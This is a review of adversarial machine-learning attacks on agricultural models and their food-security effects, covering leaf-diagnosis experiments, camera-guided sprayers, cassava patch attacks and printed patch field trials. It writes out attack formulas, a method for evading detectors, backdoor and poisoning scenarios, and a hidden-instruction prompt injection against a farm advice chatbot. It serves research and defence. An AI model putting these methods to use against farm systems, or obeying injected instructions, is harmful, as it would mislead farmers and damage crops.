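# Adversarial machine learning attacks on agriculture and their consequences for food security

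## How farms use machine learning, and what counts as an attack on it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make a machine-learning model fail, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, developers collect thousands of leaf photographs, each labelled with a disease, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The model then predicts the disease in unlabelled photographs. It relies on statistical patterns in the data, which may not be the features a plant pathologist would look at, so someone can deliberately cause a wrong answer by altering a photograph in the right way or tampering with the training examples.

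Farms now use machine learning models for tasks ranging from identifying crop diseases to opening spray nozzles. The harm an attacker could do depends on what the model controls and whether a person checks its output before it affects the crop.

### What the models do on a farm

Farmers can use machine learning to diagnose crop diseases from photographs. A farmer photographs a leaf, the model returns the name of a disease or "healthy", and the farmer decides whether to treat the field. *Internet of things enabled smart agriculture* (Thilakarathne, Abu Bakar and colleagues, 2025) lists disease diagnosis among the ordinary uses of farm sensors, along with irrigation, pest control and soil monitoring. The farmer checks the model's output, but this check may be weak because a farmer who could identify the disease unaided would have little need for the app.

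Camera-guided sprayers work too fast for the driver to approve each weed they target. In See & Spray, which the American machinery maker Deere launched in 2021, cameras along the spray boom photograph the ground, onboard processors identify the weeds, and individual nozzles open over them. John Deere (2025) gives a top speed of 15 miles an hour, or 22 feet a second, and says the system scans more than 2,500 square feet a second. The driver can still notice if the boom sprays nothing or everything. Camera-guided weeders work in much the same way, but use a blade or a laser instead of a nozzle.

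*Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (Rasool, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a small research sprayer that uses two models to process camera images. One detects weeds, and the other outlines each plant's canopy. A controller then classifies the canopy as small, medium or large and opens the valve for a matching dose. The whole sequence takes less than a quarter of a second, with no human involved. The study helps explain how such machines work, but the team tested the sprayer indoors on 15 potted hibiscus plants, which provides very little evidence of how such machines perform in a field.

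A wrong output from the newest commercial version of See & Spray could affect more crops and treatments than before. According to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026), the model year 2027 version covers wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans as well as corn and soybeans. It can also vary the rate of fungicide, nutrients and harvest aids as it moves, according to how much living plant matter the cameras detect. The same images that control the sprayer are used to map weed pressure and crop emergence, and farmers use these maps to make decisions later in the season.

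Greenhouse and irrigation systems take in readings of temperature, humidity, light and soil moisture, often with a weather forecast, and output a setting for a vent, heater or valve. The system usually applies the setting directly, within limits set by the grower, who checks the results afterwards. The savings can be large; *A Perspective on Security of Smart Farming* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2025) cites blueberry growers in Chile whose soil sensors cut irrigation water use by 70 percent. Many of these controllers still follow fixed rules, such as watering whenever the soil dries past a set point, and contain no learned model.

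Machine learning models use satellite images to map what grows in each field or estimate the coming harvest across a region or country. Statistical offices, insurers, grain traders and relief agencies use these maps and forecasts, usually alongside other evidence. The products have no direct effect on plants, so a false map would first change where money or grain shipments go.

Livestock monitoring systems collect location, movement and feeding data from collars, ear tags and cameras, and send an alert when an animal may be ill or has strayed. A person then checks the animal. Robotic milking and precision feeding are exceptions because those machines act on the readings automatically.

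The newest use is chatbots that advise farmers. They take a question, sometimes with the farm's own records, and reply in text. In September 2026, Deere introduced an assistant named JD, which draws on years of field and machine data "while keeping farmers in control", in the words of High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026). As with the diagnosis app, the farmer decides what to do with the advice, but someone who asked because he didn't know the answer may not be able to check much of it.

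### How many farms use them

No official survey counts how many farms use machine learning. The closest figure comes from the US Department of Agriculture's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), which reports that 22 percent of American farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27 percent in 2023. The survey question covered satellite-guided steering, yield monitors, soil maps, drones, electronic tags and robotic milking, many of which don't use machine learning. Use also varied widely by state, with half the farms in North Dakota and 42 percent in Iowa and Illinois answering yes, compared with 4 percent in West Virginia.

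The 22 percent figure understates how much of the food supply passes through these tools, because USDA counts as a farm any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of produce a year. Among large crop farms, 68 percent use tools such as yield monitors, yield maps and soil maps, according to FERN's *Two thirds of large crop farms use precision agriculture technology, says report*. Fewer figures are available for livestock. The Hawai‘i Department of Agriculture and Biosecurity's *Farm Technology Increasing According to National Statistical Report* (2025) notes a significant rise in GPS livestock trackers in that one state since 2019.

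Camera-guided spraying is the use with the clearest figures, though they all come from John Deere, which sells the system. John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024) reports that customers used it on a little over one million acres that year. In 2025 the total passed five million acres, an area larger than New Jersey, and John Deere reported that customers used nearly 50 percent less non-residual herbicide (the type that kills weeds already standing). The company can count the acres because it charges many of these customers by the acre. There is no total for 2026, but in Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, an executive told investors that customers were using the system on "significantly more acres" than the year before, and that about one-third of the North American sprayers then on order included it. Daily's (2026) interview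 with another Deere executive, *Inside John Deere’s tech innovation strategy*, describes adoption as still growing in December.

Five million acres is about 1% of the 520 million "engaged acres" that Deere & Co. reports across its nearly 1.2 million connected machines, so automatic spraying by camera is still a small part of what farmers do with the company's software. But when thousands of machines run the same model, a weakness in it is a security risk for all of them, whereas a farmer's own misjudgement affects only that farm.

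### The kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for the field, currently set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's aim, access and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, it separates three aims: causing wrong outputs (an integrity violation), making the model useless to others (an availability breakdown), and extracting information about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). Wrong outputs are the main concern for crops.

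An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself, so that it gives a wrong output. For example, somebody might alter a photograph of a blighted potato leaf so that a diagnosis app returns "healthy". This alteration is called a perturbation, and researchers usually keep it below a stated size so that a person would not notice it. An attacker can also use an adversarial patch, which is a small, visible pattern placed in the scene or the image that makes the model misread what is around it.

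A poisoning attack comes earlier, while the model is learning, and corrupts the data or updates it learns from. If a diagnosis app is retrained on pictures that users send in, an attacker could submit many pictures of diseased leaves labeled "healthy", and the next version would carry the error to every user. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning through updates is most prevalent in federated learning, where many sites train one shared model by sending in updates while keeping their own data, and in supply chains, where a supplier of model technology may add malicious code.

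A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A weed detector with a backdoor would pass every ordinary test and spray correctly for months, then treat weeds as crop wherever a particular mark came into view. The attacker normally needs access to the training data and, later, to the scene in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both. That makes them harder to carry out than the other two kinds of attack, and harder to find by testing.

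Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as might a former engineer at a sprayer company who kept a copy of its files. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, like anyone who sends photographs to a phone app and reads the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only ordinary access. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. A high success rate with white-box access therefore measures the model's weakness but is a poor guide to what a stranger could do to a working farm.

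Advice chatbots are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which the NIST taxonomy lists under generative AI. The attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the chatbot will later read. For example, an online guide to fungicides might contain a hidden line that steers the chatbot towards the wrong product, and the farmer would never see it.

Nobody can yet prove that a widely used model is safe from all these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where formal proofs of security exist under certain conditions. Most defences for models are supported by tests rather than proofs, and a new attack method can defeat them.

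### Attacks, intrusions and honest mistakes

A camera-guided sprayer could leave a strip of weeds standing for several reasons. Someone may have tampered with the model's input or its training, which is an attack on the model. An intruder may instead have got into the farm's account and switched off part of the boom, which is an ordinary cyberattack on operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment) and does not involve the model. Or the model may have made a mistake without any attacker, because dust covered the lens or the weeds were at a growth stage missing from the training pictures. The strip looks the same in all three cases, and an investigator would need the machine logs and stored images to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinctions, leaving attacks on the platforms around a model to traditional cybersecurity and excluding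 failures, such as inaccuracy, that arise without an adversary.

Models make mistakes without being attacked often enough that the third explanation is the natural first guess. In the indoor trial by Rasool and colleagues, which involved no attack, the model that detected plants was nearly perfect, but the one that outlined their canopies had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.52. Only about half the outlines it drew were right, and it missed about half of those it should have drawn.

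An intrusion can also be the first step of an attack on a model. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who got onto the local network of a smart irrigation system and hijacked its connection to a weather service. Network engineers have known about this type of break-in for decades. If the controller waters by a fixed rule, a false forecast is plain data tampering. If a learned model sets the amount of water from the forecast, the attacker can choose forecast values that produce a harmful setting, which is an evasion attack. Securing the network, rather than only defending the model, would have kept this attacker out.

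### Who might do it, and why

Researchers at a US counterterrorism centre wrote in The Conversation during the Biden administration that extremists, terrorists and adversarial governments might attack farm machinery to disrupt food production. In their example, an attacker tampers with fertiliser equipment so that a farmer unknowingly applies too much or too little nitrogen, which leads to a poor harvest or a polluted field. The actual incidents they cited were ransomware attacks and data theft by criminal groups against food companies. They cited no case involving terrorists or governments, and argued only that the opportunity for such attacks exists.

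Extortion is the motive with documented cases, but it doesn't fit attacks on models well, because an extortionist needs the victim to notice quickly. Locking a company's files does that with less effort than misleading its weed detector. The same researchers thought individual farms might not be ideal targets for ransomware.

An attack that goes unnoticed is much better suited to fraud. A landowner might want a satellite model to record a false crop failure for an insurance claim, or a subsidised crop that was never planted. Li and colleagues point out that a thief could also use stolen data, even soil-moisture readings, to estimate yields and manipulate markets. These attackers have no interest in destroying food, and the losses fall on insurers, governments or other traders.

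Sabotage could come from a competitor, an aggrieved employee or a political extremist. An employee may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. States have the most patience and money, and could try to compromise a supplier whose software runs on many farms. They are also the most likely to want damage on a national scale. But they have older ways to cause it, so an attack through farm models would need some advantage over those, such as being easy to mistake for bad luck.

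### What food security means

Food security means that everyone has reliable access to enough safe and nutritious food. Governments agreed on a similar definition at the World Food Summit of 1996, and analysts usually divide food security into four dimensions. Availability is whether the food exists, from harvests, stocks or imports. Access is whether people can reach and afford it. Use, often called "utilisation", is whether the food is safe and nourishing and whether people have the clean water, fuel and health to benefit from it. Stability is whether the other three hold from month to month and year to year.

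An attack on a farm model could affect any of the four dimensions of food security: availability, access, use and stability. Weeds or disease left untreated reduce availability. A false harvest forecast could raise prices and so reduce access, even if every field yields normally. Too much pesticide on a crop would affect use. Stability would suffer if the same fault struck many farms in one season, or returned the next. But a farm can lose a whole crop without anyone going hungry, because stocks, trade and other growers make up the difference. Poor households can also go hungry when food is plentiful, because they can't afford it.

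## Experiments that alter whole photographs of leaves

Much of the experimental work on attacks against agricultural models uses photographs of leaves. Researchers train a model to identify diseases, check that it does so correctly, and then change every pixel of the test photographs by a small amount chosen to cause errors. They usually measure the effect of such an evasion attack by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

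### How a tiny change can flip a diagnosis

A computer stores a colour photograph as a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for diagnosis models, therefore has 150,528 values. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and software often divides it by 255 to give a range of 0 to 1. One step of brightness is then 1/255, or about 0.004, which is too small for a person to notice.

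Imagine a very simple model that multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "diseased" and a total below zero means "healthy". The weights are tiny, averaging 0.001 if we ignore whether they are positive or negative. A photograph of a blighted leaf scores 0.5, so the model calls it diseased. An attacker who knows the weights now lowers every input that has a positive weight by 1/255, and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, and together they shift it by

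150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

The score falls from 0.5 to about −0.09, and the model calls the leaf healthy.

Random specks of the same size would barely change the score, because about half would raise it and half would lower it. If all the weights were of similar size, the typical shift would be about 0.0015, almost 400 times smaller than the attacker's. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail under attack.

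Real diagnosis models are neural networks, which are far more complicated than a weighted sum. But Mwaibale, Mduma and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases using Fast Gradient Sign Method–trained Vision*, give the usual explanation for why the same trick works on them: many networks behave in a nearly linear way, partly because that makes them easier to train. The attacker can't read off one fixed weight per pixel, but can calculate the gradient, which shows how fast the model's error would grow if each input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method uses it in a single step:

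x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original photograph, y is its correct label and θ represents the model's internal settings. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the photograph. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. The attacker changes every pixel value by ε, the chosen limit, in the direction that increases the loss.

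In a network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step can overshoot. The basic iterative method takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x′ₜ = Clip(x′ₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x′ₜ₋₁, y)))

The Clip operation pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. Projected gradient descent works in nearly the same way but begins from a random point within the limit. A momentum version keeps a running total of past gradients, so that one misleading step doesn't send the search off course:

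gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

It then steps in the direction of sign(gₜ₊₁). μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and dividing by ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops any one step from dominating. The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest change that still produces a wrong answer.

### How far accuracy falls

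Luo, Li and Zheng (2021), in *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease*, describe their work as the first on attacks against plant disease models. They used 3,171 photographs of apple leaves, of which 1,645 were healthy and the rest had scab, black rot or cedar apple rust. They trained four well-known networks on 80 percent of the photographs and tested them on the other 20 percent. Some versions only separated healthy leaves from diseased ones, while others identified the disease. Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 99.67 to 100 percent.

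The team then ran four attacks (fast gradient sign, basic iterative, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner), with limits on the change to each pixel ranging from 0.2/255 to 4/255. Every network's accuracy dropped sharply as the limit grew, and the three iterative attacks did more damage than the single-step one. At 1/255, which is one brightness level, the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

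The curves in which Luo and colleagues show these results understate the damage because the team altered only half of each test set. A model that failed on every altered photograph would still get nearly all the others right, so its reported accuracy could hardly fall below 50 percent. A model with a reported accuracy of 60 percent would have got only about 20 percent of the altered photographs right.

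Two studies from Guilin University of Technology in China report error rates directly. Both used PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,303 leaf photographs in 38 categories, which was also the source of Luo and colleagues' apple leaves. *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack Using SimAM-EfficientNet and GP-MI-FGSM* (You, Lu and Tang, 2023) describes a network with 99.31 percent accuracy and a momentum-based attack on it. The attack resizes the picture and adjusts its contrast during the search, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on details specific to one version of the picture. The error rate rose to 87.6 percent according to the paper's summary, although a later comparison in the paper implies about 90.6 percent.

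Li and Lu (2023), in *Plant Disease Classification and Adversarial Attack based CL-CondenseNetV2 and WT-MI-FGSM*, ran a similar experiment on a modified version of CondenseNetV2, a compact network. The modified network was 99.45 percent accurate on ordinary photographs, but its error rate under their strongest attack was 89.8 percent. Four other networks had error rates of 94.7 to 99.4 percent. The refinements in the new attack made only a modest difference, because the basic single-step method already caused error rates of 85.9 to 92.1 percent across the five networks. An attacker with access to the model would therefore not need a sophisticated technique.

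It is hard to say how visible these changes were because both Guilin studies set the limit at 0.3 without giving the scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that would be about 76 steps of brightness, 19 times the largest change in the apple study, and a person would probably see it. But Li and Lu rescaled their images by the mean and standard deviation before training, so the 0.3 may refer to the rescaled values. The real change would then be smaller, though probably still larger than any Luo and colleagues tried. Both teams show sample pictures and say that the human eye can hardly detect the difference.

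The safest network also varied between studies. VGG-16, an older and very large design, held up best in the apple tests and worst in both Guilin studies. The studies used different limits, attacks and photographs, so a developer can't use these results to pick a naturally resistant network.

### Detecting altered photographs

One defence is to leave the diagnosis network unchanged and add a second program that detects altered photographs. Luo and colleagues tried several such detectors, and the best combined kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty. Kernel density measures how close the network's internal description of a photograph is to its descriptions of training photographs with the same label. This can help because the network may classify an altered photograph as a healthy leaf even when its internal description of the photograph is unusual. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the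 diagnosis varies when it is repeated with random parts of the network switched off.

The combined detector scored between 0.987 and 1 on a test set in which half the photographs were altered, so guessing would have scored about 0.5. Another measurement, which had done better on standard image collections, scored only 0.571 to 0.807 on apple leaves. A detector that works on photographs of everyday objects may therefore not work on crops.

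Those near-perfect scores came from detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on. When Luo and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another, most combinations still worked, but some failed badly. In the worst case, a detector trained on the basic iterative method scored 0.622 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Detectors trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack scored at least 0.983 against each of the other three, so a defender who can train on only one attack has good reason to choose that one.

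A harder test is an attacker who knows about the detector. In the apple study, the attacks aimed only to change the diagnosis and took no account of whether the result looked suspicious. An informed attacker can search for a photograph that fools both programs at once, by maximising

J(θ, x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight to give it. The search now rejects changes that cause a wrong diagnosis but set off the alarm. There may be fewer suitable changes, but with 150,528 numbers to adjust, the attacker has a great deal of room.

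In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran tests of this kind on ten published detectors, including versions of both measurements that Luo and colleagues later combined, and evaded all ten. Luo and colleagues chose detection because researchers had already partly or wholly defeated several other kinds of defence. They did not test their detector against an informed attacker, so their scores apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.

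False alarms are also a problem in everyday use. The test set held only about 317 unaltered photographs, so even a perfect score is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 1 percent. If one in every 10,000 photographs sent to a phone app were altered, a 1 percent rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

### Training on altered photographs

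Adversarial training instead teaches the model with altered photographs, which developers create during training and label correctly. *Explainability-Driven Leaf Disease Classification Using Adversarial Training and Knowledge Distillation* (Echim, Tăiatu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements for leaves because it reports tests on both altered and unaltered photographs. The study used 55,448 pictures in 39 categories and a small network that reached 97.75 percent accuracy after ordinary training. Eight attacks cut its accuracy to between 0.11 and 18.58 percent. The table gives the results for four of them.

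| Attack | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.64% | 56.12% | 79.98% |
| Basic iterative | 10.95% | 83.46% | 94.70% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.51% | 51.31% | 83.52% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.11% | 51.29% | 77.17% |

The training helped a great deal, but a model trained against projected gradient descent still misclassified almost half the altered photographs. It also misclassified about one ordinary photograph in six, which would make it worse than the model it replaced on farms that nobody attacks.

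Only the basic iterative method left accuracy high in both columns. A repeated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step with the same limit, but this one did less to the ordinary model. Echim and colleagues don't state the limits they used. The most likely explanation is that their steps were too small to use up the allowed change, which would have made the attack easier to defend against.

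The models did worse on diseases with few photographs than these accuracy figures suggest. The categories ranged from about 100 photographs to more than 5,500, so the large ones dominate the average. Echim and colleagues also calculated a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives every category equal weight. For the model trained and tested on the fast gradient sign method, this score was 41.93 percent, while accuracy was 56.12 percent. They tested each trained model only against the attack it had trained on and left unfamiliar attacks for future work.

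Other teams report that adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary photographs. You and colleagues added 10,000 altered pictures to their training set, and accuracy rose from 99.47 to 99.78 percent. Li and Lu saw a rise from 99.45 to 99.71 percent. These gains are evidence that altered pictures can be useful training material. Neither team reports how often its attack succeeded after the extra training, so the results don't show whether the models became more secure.

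Mwaibale and colleagues used mobile phones to collect 59,072 photographs on bean farms in southern Tanzania. They trained a vision transformer, a network that compares patches across the whole picture, to recognise rust and anthracnose. Accuracy was 99.40 percent with adversarial training and 97.40 percent without it. They also attacked both models with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.05 and report that the adversarially trained model performed better at every limit, but give no accuracy figures for that test. Training against projected gradient descent made the model slightly more robust but took three times as long, so they chose the faster single-step method.

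Several recent studies report robustness that is hard to believe. *CottonLeafVision* (Ahamed, Easha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its cotton disease model was 98.33 percent accurate with no perturbation and 99.06 percent accurate at a perturbation limit of 0.2. The study scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.2 is 51 steps of brightness, nearly 13 times the largest change in the apple study. An effective attack that large should do serious damage, even to a well-defended model. *TeaLeafVision* (2026) reports similar results for tea, with accuracy between 98.7 and 99.2 percent at every limit, and *LeafLife* (2026) reports 97.7 to 98.1 percent for grapes.

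Ahamed and colleagues don't name the attack where they describe the test. They list a separate number of training rounds for each limit, which suggests they trained a new model each time. They may then have measured each model's accuracy on unaltered photographs, or used a very weak attack. Either would explain the flat figures without showing that the model is secure.

Mandal, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease*, used the same layout for lemon leaves but got a much more plausible pattern. Accuracy fell from 99.62 percent with no perturbation to 84.70 percent at a limit of 0.1 and 45.14 percent at 0.2. They don't name the attack either, and their results heading names a different network from the one they built, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The cotton and lemon collections include leafhopper and spider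 mite damage, but the pictures show leaves, so the results may not apply to models that identify the insects themselves.

A third approach is to clean each photograph before diagnosis. In *Multi-Scale Convolutional Reconstruction Defense Against Adversarial and Real-World Corruptions in Plant Disease*, Bappi, Shakhakarmi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild leaf pictures that had parts missing. They hoped that rebuilding an altered photograph would remove the attacker's changes but keep the spots and edges that identify a disease. Their diagnosis model was 98.98 percent accurate on clean PlantVillage pictures of pepper, potato and tomato leaves. Accuracy fell to 65.22 percent under a mixture of attacks and ordinary image faults such as blur and fog, and cleaning raised it to 85.64 percent.

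The 65.22 percent figure includes the ordinary faults, so it does not measure robust accuracy. The separate results for attacks are more useful. With a limit of 8/255, accuracy after cleaning was 84.27 percent for the fast gradient sign method, 69.56 percent for projected gradient descent and 71.12 percent for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bappi and colleagues altered the pictures before cleaning them, apparently without letting the attacks take the cleaning step into account. As with the detector, an attacker who knew about the cleaning could search for changes that survive it.

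Models that analyse hyperspectral images may be even harder to protect. Hyperspectral cameras record many narrow bands of light instead of just red, green and blue, which can reveal differences between plants that the eye can't see. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the models' reliance on subtle patterns across neighbouring bands, which an attacker's changes can distort or erase. The study proposes two training methods suited to such images and tests them on four benchmark collections, not on a working crop-monitoring service.

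### From altered files to farms

PlantVillage makes the diagnosis unusually easy. Li and Lu note that its photographs come from research stations linked to American universities, and they typically show a single leaf against a plain background. In a field, leaves overlap, shadows fall across them and several problems can appear on one plant. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025), which used 223,073 leaf images from 23 fields, starts from the finding that diagnosis systems often lose accuracy when conditions differ from those in training.

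Field conditions could make an attack easier or harder. If a model classifies a shaded, dusty leaf with low confidence, it takes a smaller change to the photograph to cause an error. But a phone may compress or resize the photograph before sending it, which could remove a change of one or two brightness steps. Experiments on clean PlantVillage files can't show which effect is larger.

The attacker also needs access to the image file. In these experiments, researchers altered pictures on their own computers. Luo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could intercept photographs between a farmer's phone and a diagnosis service. But someone in that position could instead swap in a picture of a healthy leaf, or perhaps change the returned diagnosis, without knowing any machine learning. The main advantage of a subtle perturbation is that an expert who later checked the stored photograph would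 see nothing wrong. Attackers who can't access the file need something a camera will pick up, such as the patterns in *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*.

Most of the attacks above also require white-box access, because their gradient formulas use the model's internal settings. Attackers can sometimes get around this requirement, because developers often build diagnosis models by adapting a public network. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used the public network to prepare pictures that fooled the adapted one. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) describes changes to hyperspectral images that are also designed to carry over from one model to another. However, the error rates near 90 percent in the Guilin studies come from attackers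 with full access.

An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, though some matter more to a farmer than others. Calling a diseased apple leaf healthy could delay treatment, and calling a healthy one diseased could waste a spray. Confusing two diseases might make no difference if the same product treats both. Some errors would be obvious. In an example from Echim and colleagues, the model classified an attacked photograph of squash with powdery mildew as strawberry with leaf scorch, and a squash grower would notice that the crop was wrong. None of these experiments tested whether farmers would trust the model's answers, or measured the effects on treatment or crop yield.

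## Patch attacks and the evidence from real fields

Unlike an attack on the whole photograph, a patch attack changes only a small area, but can change it as much as the attacker likes. If x is the original photograph and p is the patch, the altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacker looks for the colours of p that increase the model's error most, following the gradient much as in a whole-image attack.

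A patch is easy to see, but an attacker can print one and leave it where a camera will photograph it, without needing access to the phone, the network or the computer that runs the model. Patch attacks are the evasion attacks in the research literature that someone could most plausibly try in a field.

A printed patch has to work from camera positions that the attacker can't predict. Researchers therefore design it over many random versions of the scene, a technique called expectation over transformation:

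p* = argmaxₚ Eₜ [ J(θ, A(x, p, t), y) ]

Here A places patch p in photograph x, and t is a random combination of size, angle, position and brightness. Eₜ is the average over those combinations, and J is the model's loss, as before. The search finds a pattern that works fairly well in most conditions rather than perfectly in one.

### Patches on cassava leaves

Yuting Wu and colleagues tested patches using 21,397 photographs of cassava leaves from Uganda in *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (August 2026). Farmers had taken most of the photographs in their own gardens, and Ugandan crop scientists and AI researchers had labelled each leaf as healthy or as having bacterial blight, brown streak disease, mosaic disease or green mite damage. These photographs are much closer to what a diagnosis app receives than the PlantVillage ones.

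Most of the models were vision transformers, which divide each picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and calculate how much attention to give each one. The attack replaces one to four of those squares. If a picture covered 30 centimetres of plant, each patch would be about 2 centimetres wide.

To choose the squares, Wu and colleagues started with each square's attention score, A, from the last layer of the network. They adjusted it to favour squares with a uniform content, such as the middle of a leaf, over squares that straddle leaf and soil:

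A′ = A · (1 + λ(1 − σ²))

σ² is the variance of the network's internal description of the square, and λ sets how much that variance counts. They also tried every position on 1,000 training photographs and recorded the colour and texture of the squares where an attack had worked. Most of those squares were at least 85 percent green. The final score is A′ − β · d, where d is the distance between a new square and this profile of successful ones, and β is a weight. The patches go on the squares with the highest scores.

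The first adjustment can't have changed the order of the squares much. Wu and colleagues set λ to 8 and report that σ² was usually between 0 and 0.05, so the multiplier usually stayed between 8.6 and 9. The results for four patches, which cover 2 percent of the picture, also suggest that placement made little difference. The table gives the robust accuracy of five vision transformers, counting only photographs that each model classified correctly before the attack.

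| Model | Four patches, random placement | Four patches, scored placement |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.18% | 0.26% |
| DeepViT | 7.44% | 6.08% |
| Simple-ViT | 9.35% | 7.37% |
| DeiT | 28.85% | 25.00% |
| ViT-B | 41.38% | 38.82% |

Four patches reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero only on ViT-S, although the paper's summary says they did so on most of these models. ViT-B, the most accurate model on unaltered pictures at 85.1 percent, still got 38.8 percent right with four patches. Placing the patches at random gave accuracy within four percentage points of the scored placement on every model, and on ViT-S it lowered accuracy very slightly more.

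Placement seemed to matter more on older convolutional networks. VGG-16's accuracy was 69.6 percent with a single patch in a random position and 27.0 percent with one in the chosen position. Patches that the team had built for three transformers, without using VGG-16, cut its accuracy almost as far, to about 28 percent. ResNet-34's accuracy fell to about 17 percent whichever model the patch was built for. A patch built for another model normally does less harm than one built for the model under attack, so something other than the patch's pattern may have caused most of these errors, perhaps the part of the leaf that the patch covered.

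Patches built for other models did badly against ViT-B, the strongest model, which still scored 84 percent against those built for ViT-S. An attacker without access to ViT-B would have gained little by developing patches on the smaller ViT-S.

Wu and colleagues designed their method because generic patch attacks had worked poorly on cassava. With one patch, their method reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 67.7 percent, barely lower than the established methods Patch-Fool (68.8 percent) and LaVAN (69.0 percent). The team thinks the irregular shapes and mixed textures of plant pictures act as a natural defence. That may be right, but adding patches overcame much of it, since accuracy fell to 39 percent with four.

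The attack also succeeded far more often on healthy leaves (89.8 percent) than on leaves with mosaic disease (13.6 percent). Its success rate on the other three categories ranged from 47.9 to 61.0 percent. Mosaic leaves make up 61 percent of the collection, and the model recognised them best before the attack, identifying 96.4 percent correctly, compared with 63.1 percent of healthy leaves.

Labeling a diseased plant healthy is the less common mistake, but it is usually the more expensive one for a farmer. Cassava mosaic is a viral disease with no cure, and farmers grow cassava from stem cuttings, so a farmer who trusts the label may plant next year's crop from infected stems. Labeling a healthy plant diseased could lead the farmer to pull up good plants, but that loss doesn't spread, and a farmer looking at a healthy green leaf may doubt the label.

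Wu and colleagues tried only to make the model give any wrong answer. Someone who wanted diseased leaves to pass as healthy would have to make it choose that one label, which may be harder. The paper's figures for which labels replaced which can't be used to check this, because they include 2,320 correctly classified pictures of bacterial blight, while the whole collection has only 1,087 pictures of the disease.

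The team also tested the patches only digitally, by pasting them into image files. They used the model's gradients and attention maps to design and place the patches, which requires white-box access. They apparently computed new patches for each photograph, since they leave patches that work across a whole disease category to future work. But a real attacker would have to print the sticker before the farmer took the picture. Some slight digital changes also weakened the attack. Rotating a single patch by 15 degrees raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 67.7 to 72.7 percent, and resizing it by a fifth raised accuracy to 71.5 percent. Changing its brightness by a fifth made almost no difference.

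### What survives printing

The best evidence on printed patches comes from detectors that find vehicles in images taken from above. A patch is much easier to put on a car than on a weed, but the images have some of the same problems as those from a farm drone, including glare, dust, movement and changing distance.

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested patches on a desert property in California. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American research organisation. They attacked four versions of one detector, and the patches were very effective on a computer. One version's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.71 to 0.02. A patch of random colours in the same place left the score at 0.71.

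The team then printed patches up to 4 feet square, fixed them to the roof of a Jeep or laid them beside its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The sun caused glare, and the Jeep threw up dirt that changed how the patch looked to the camera.

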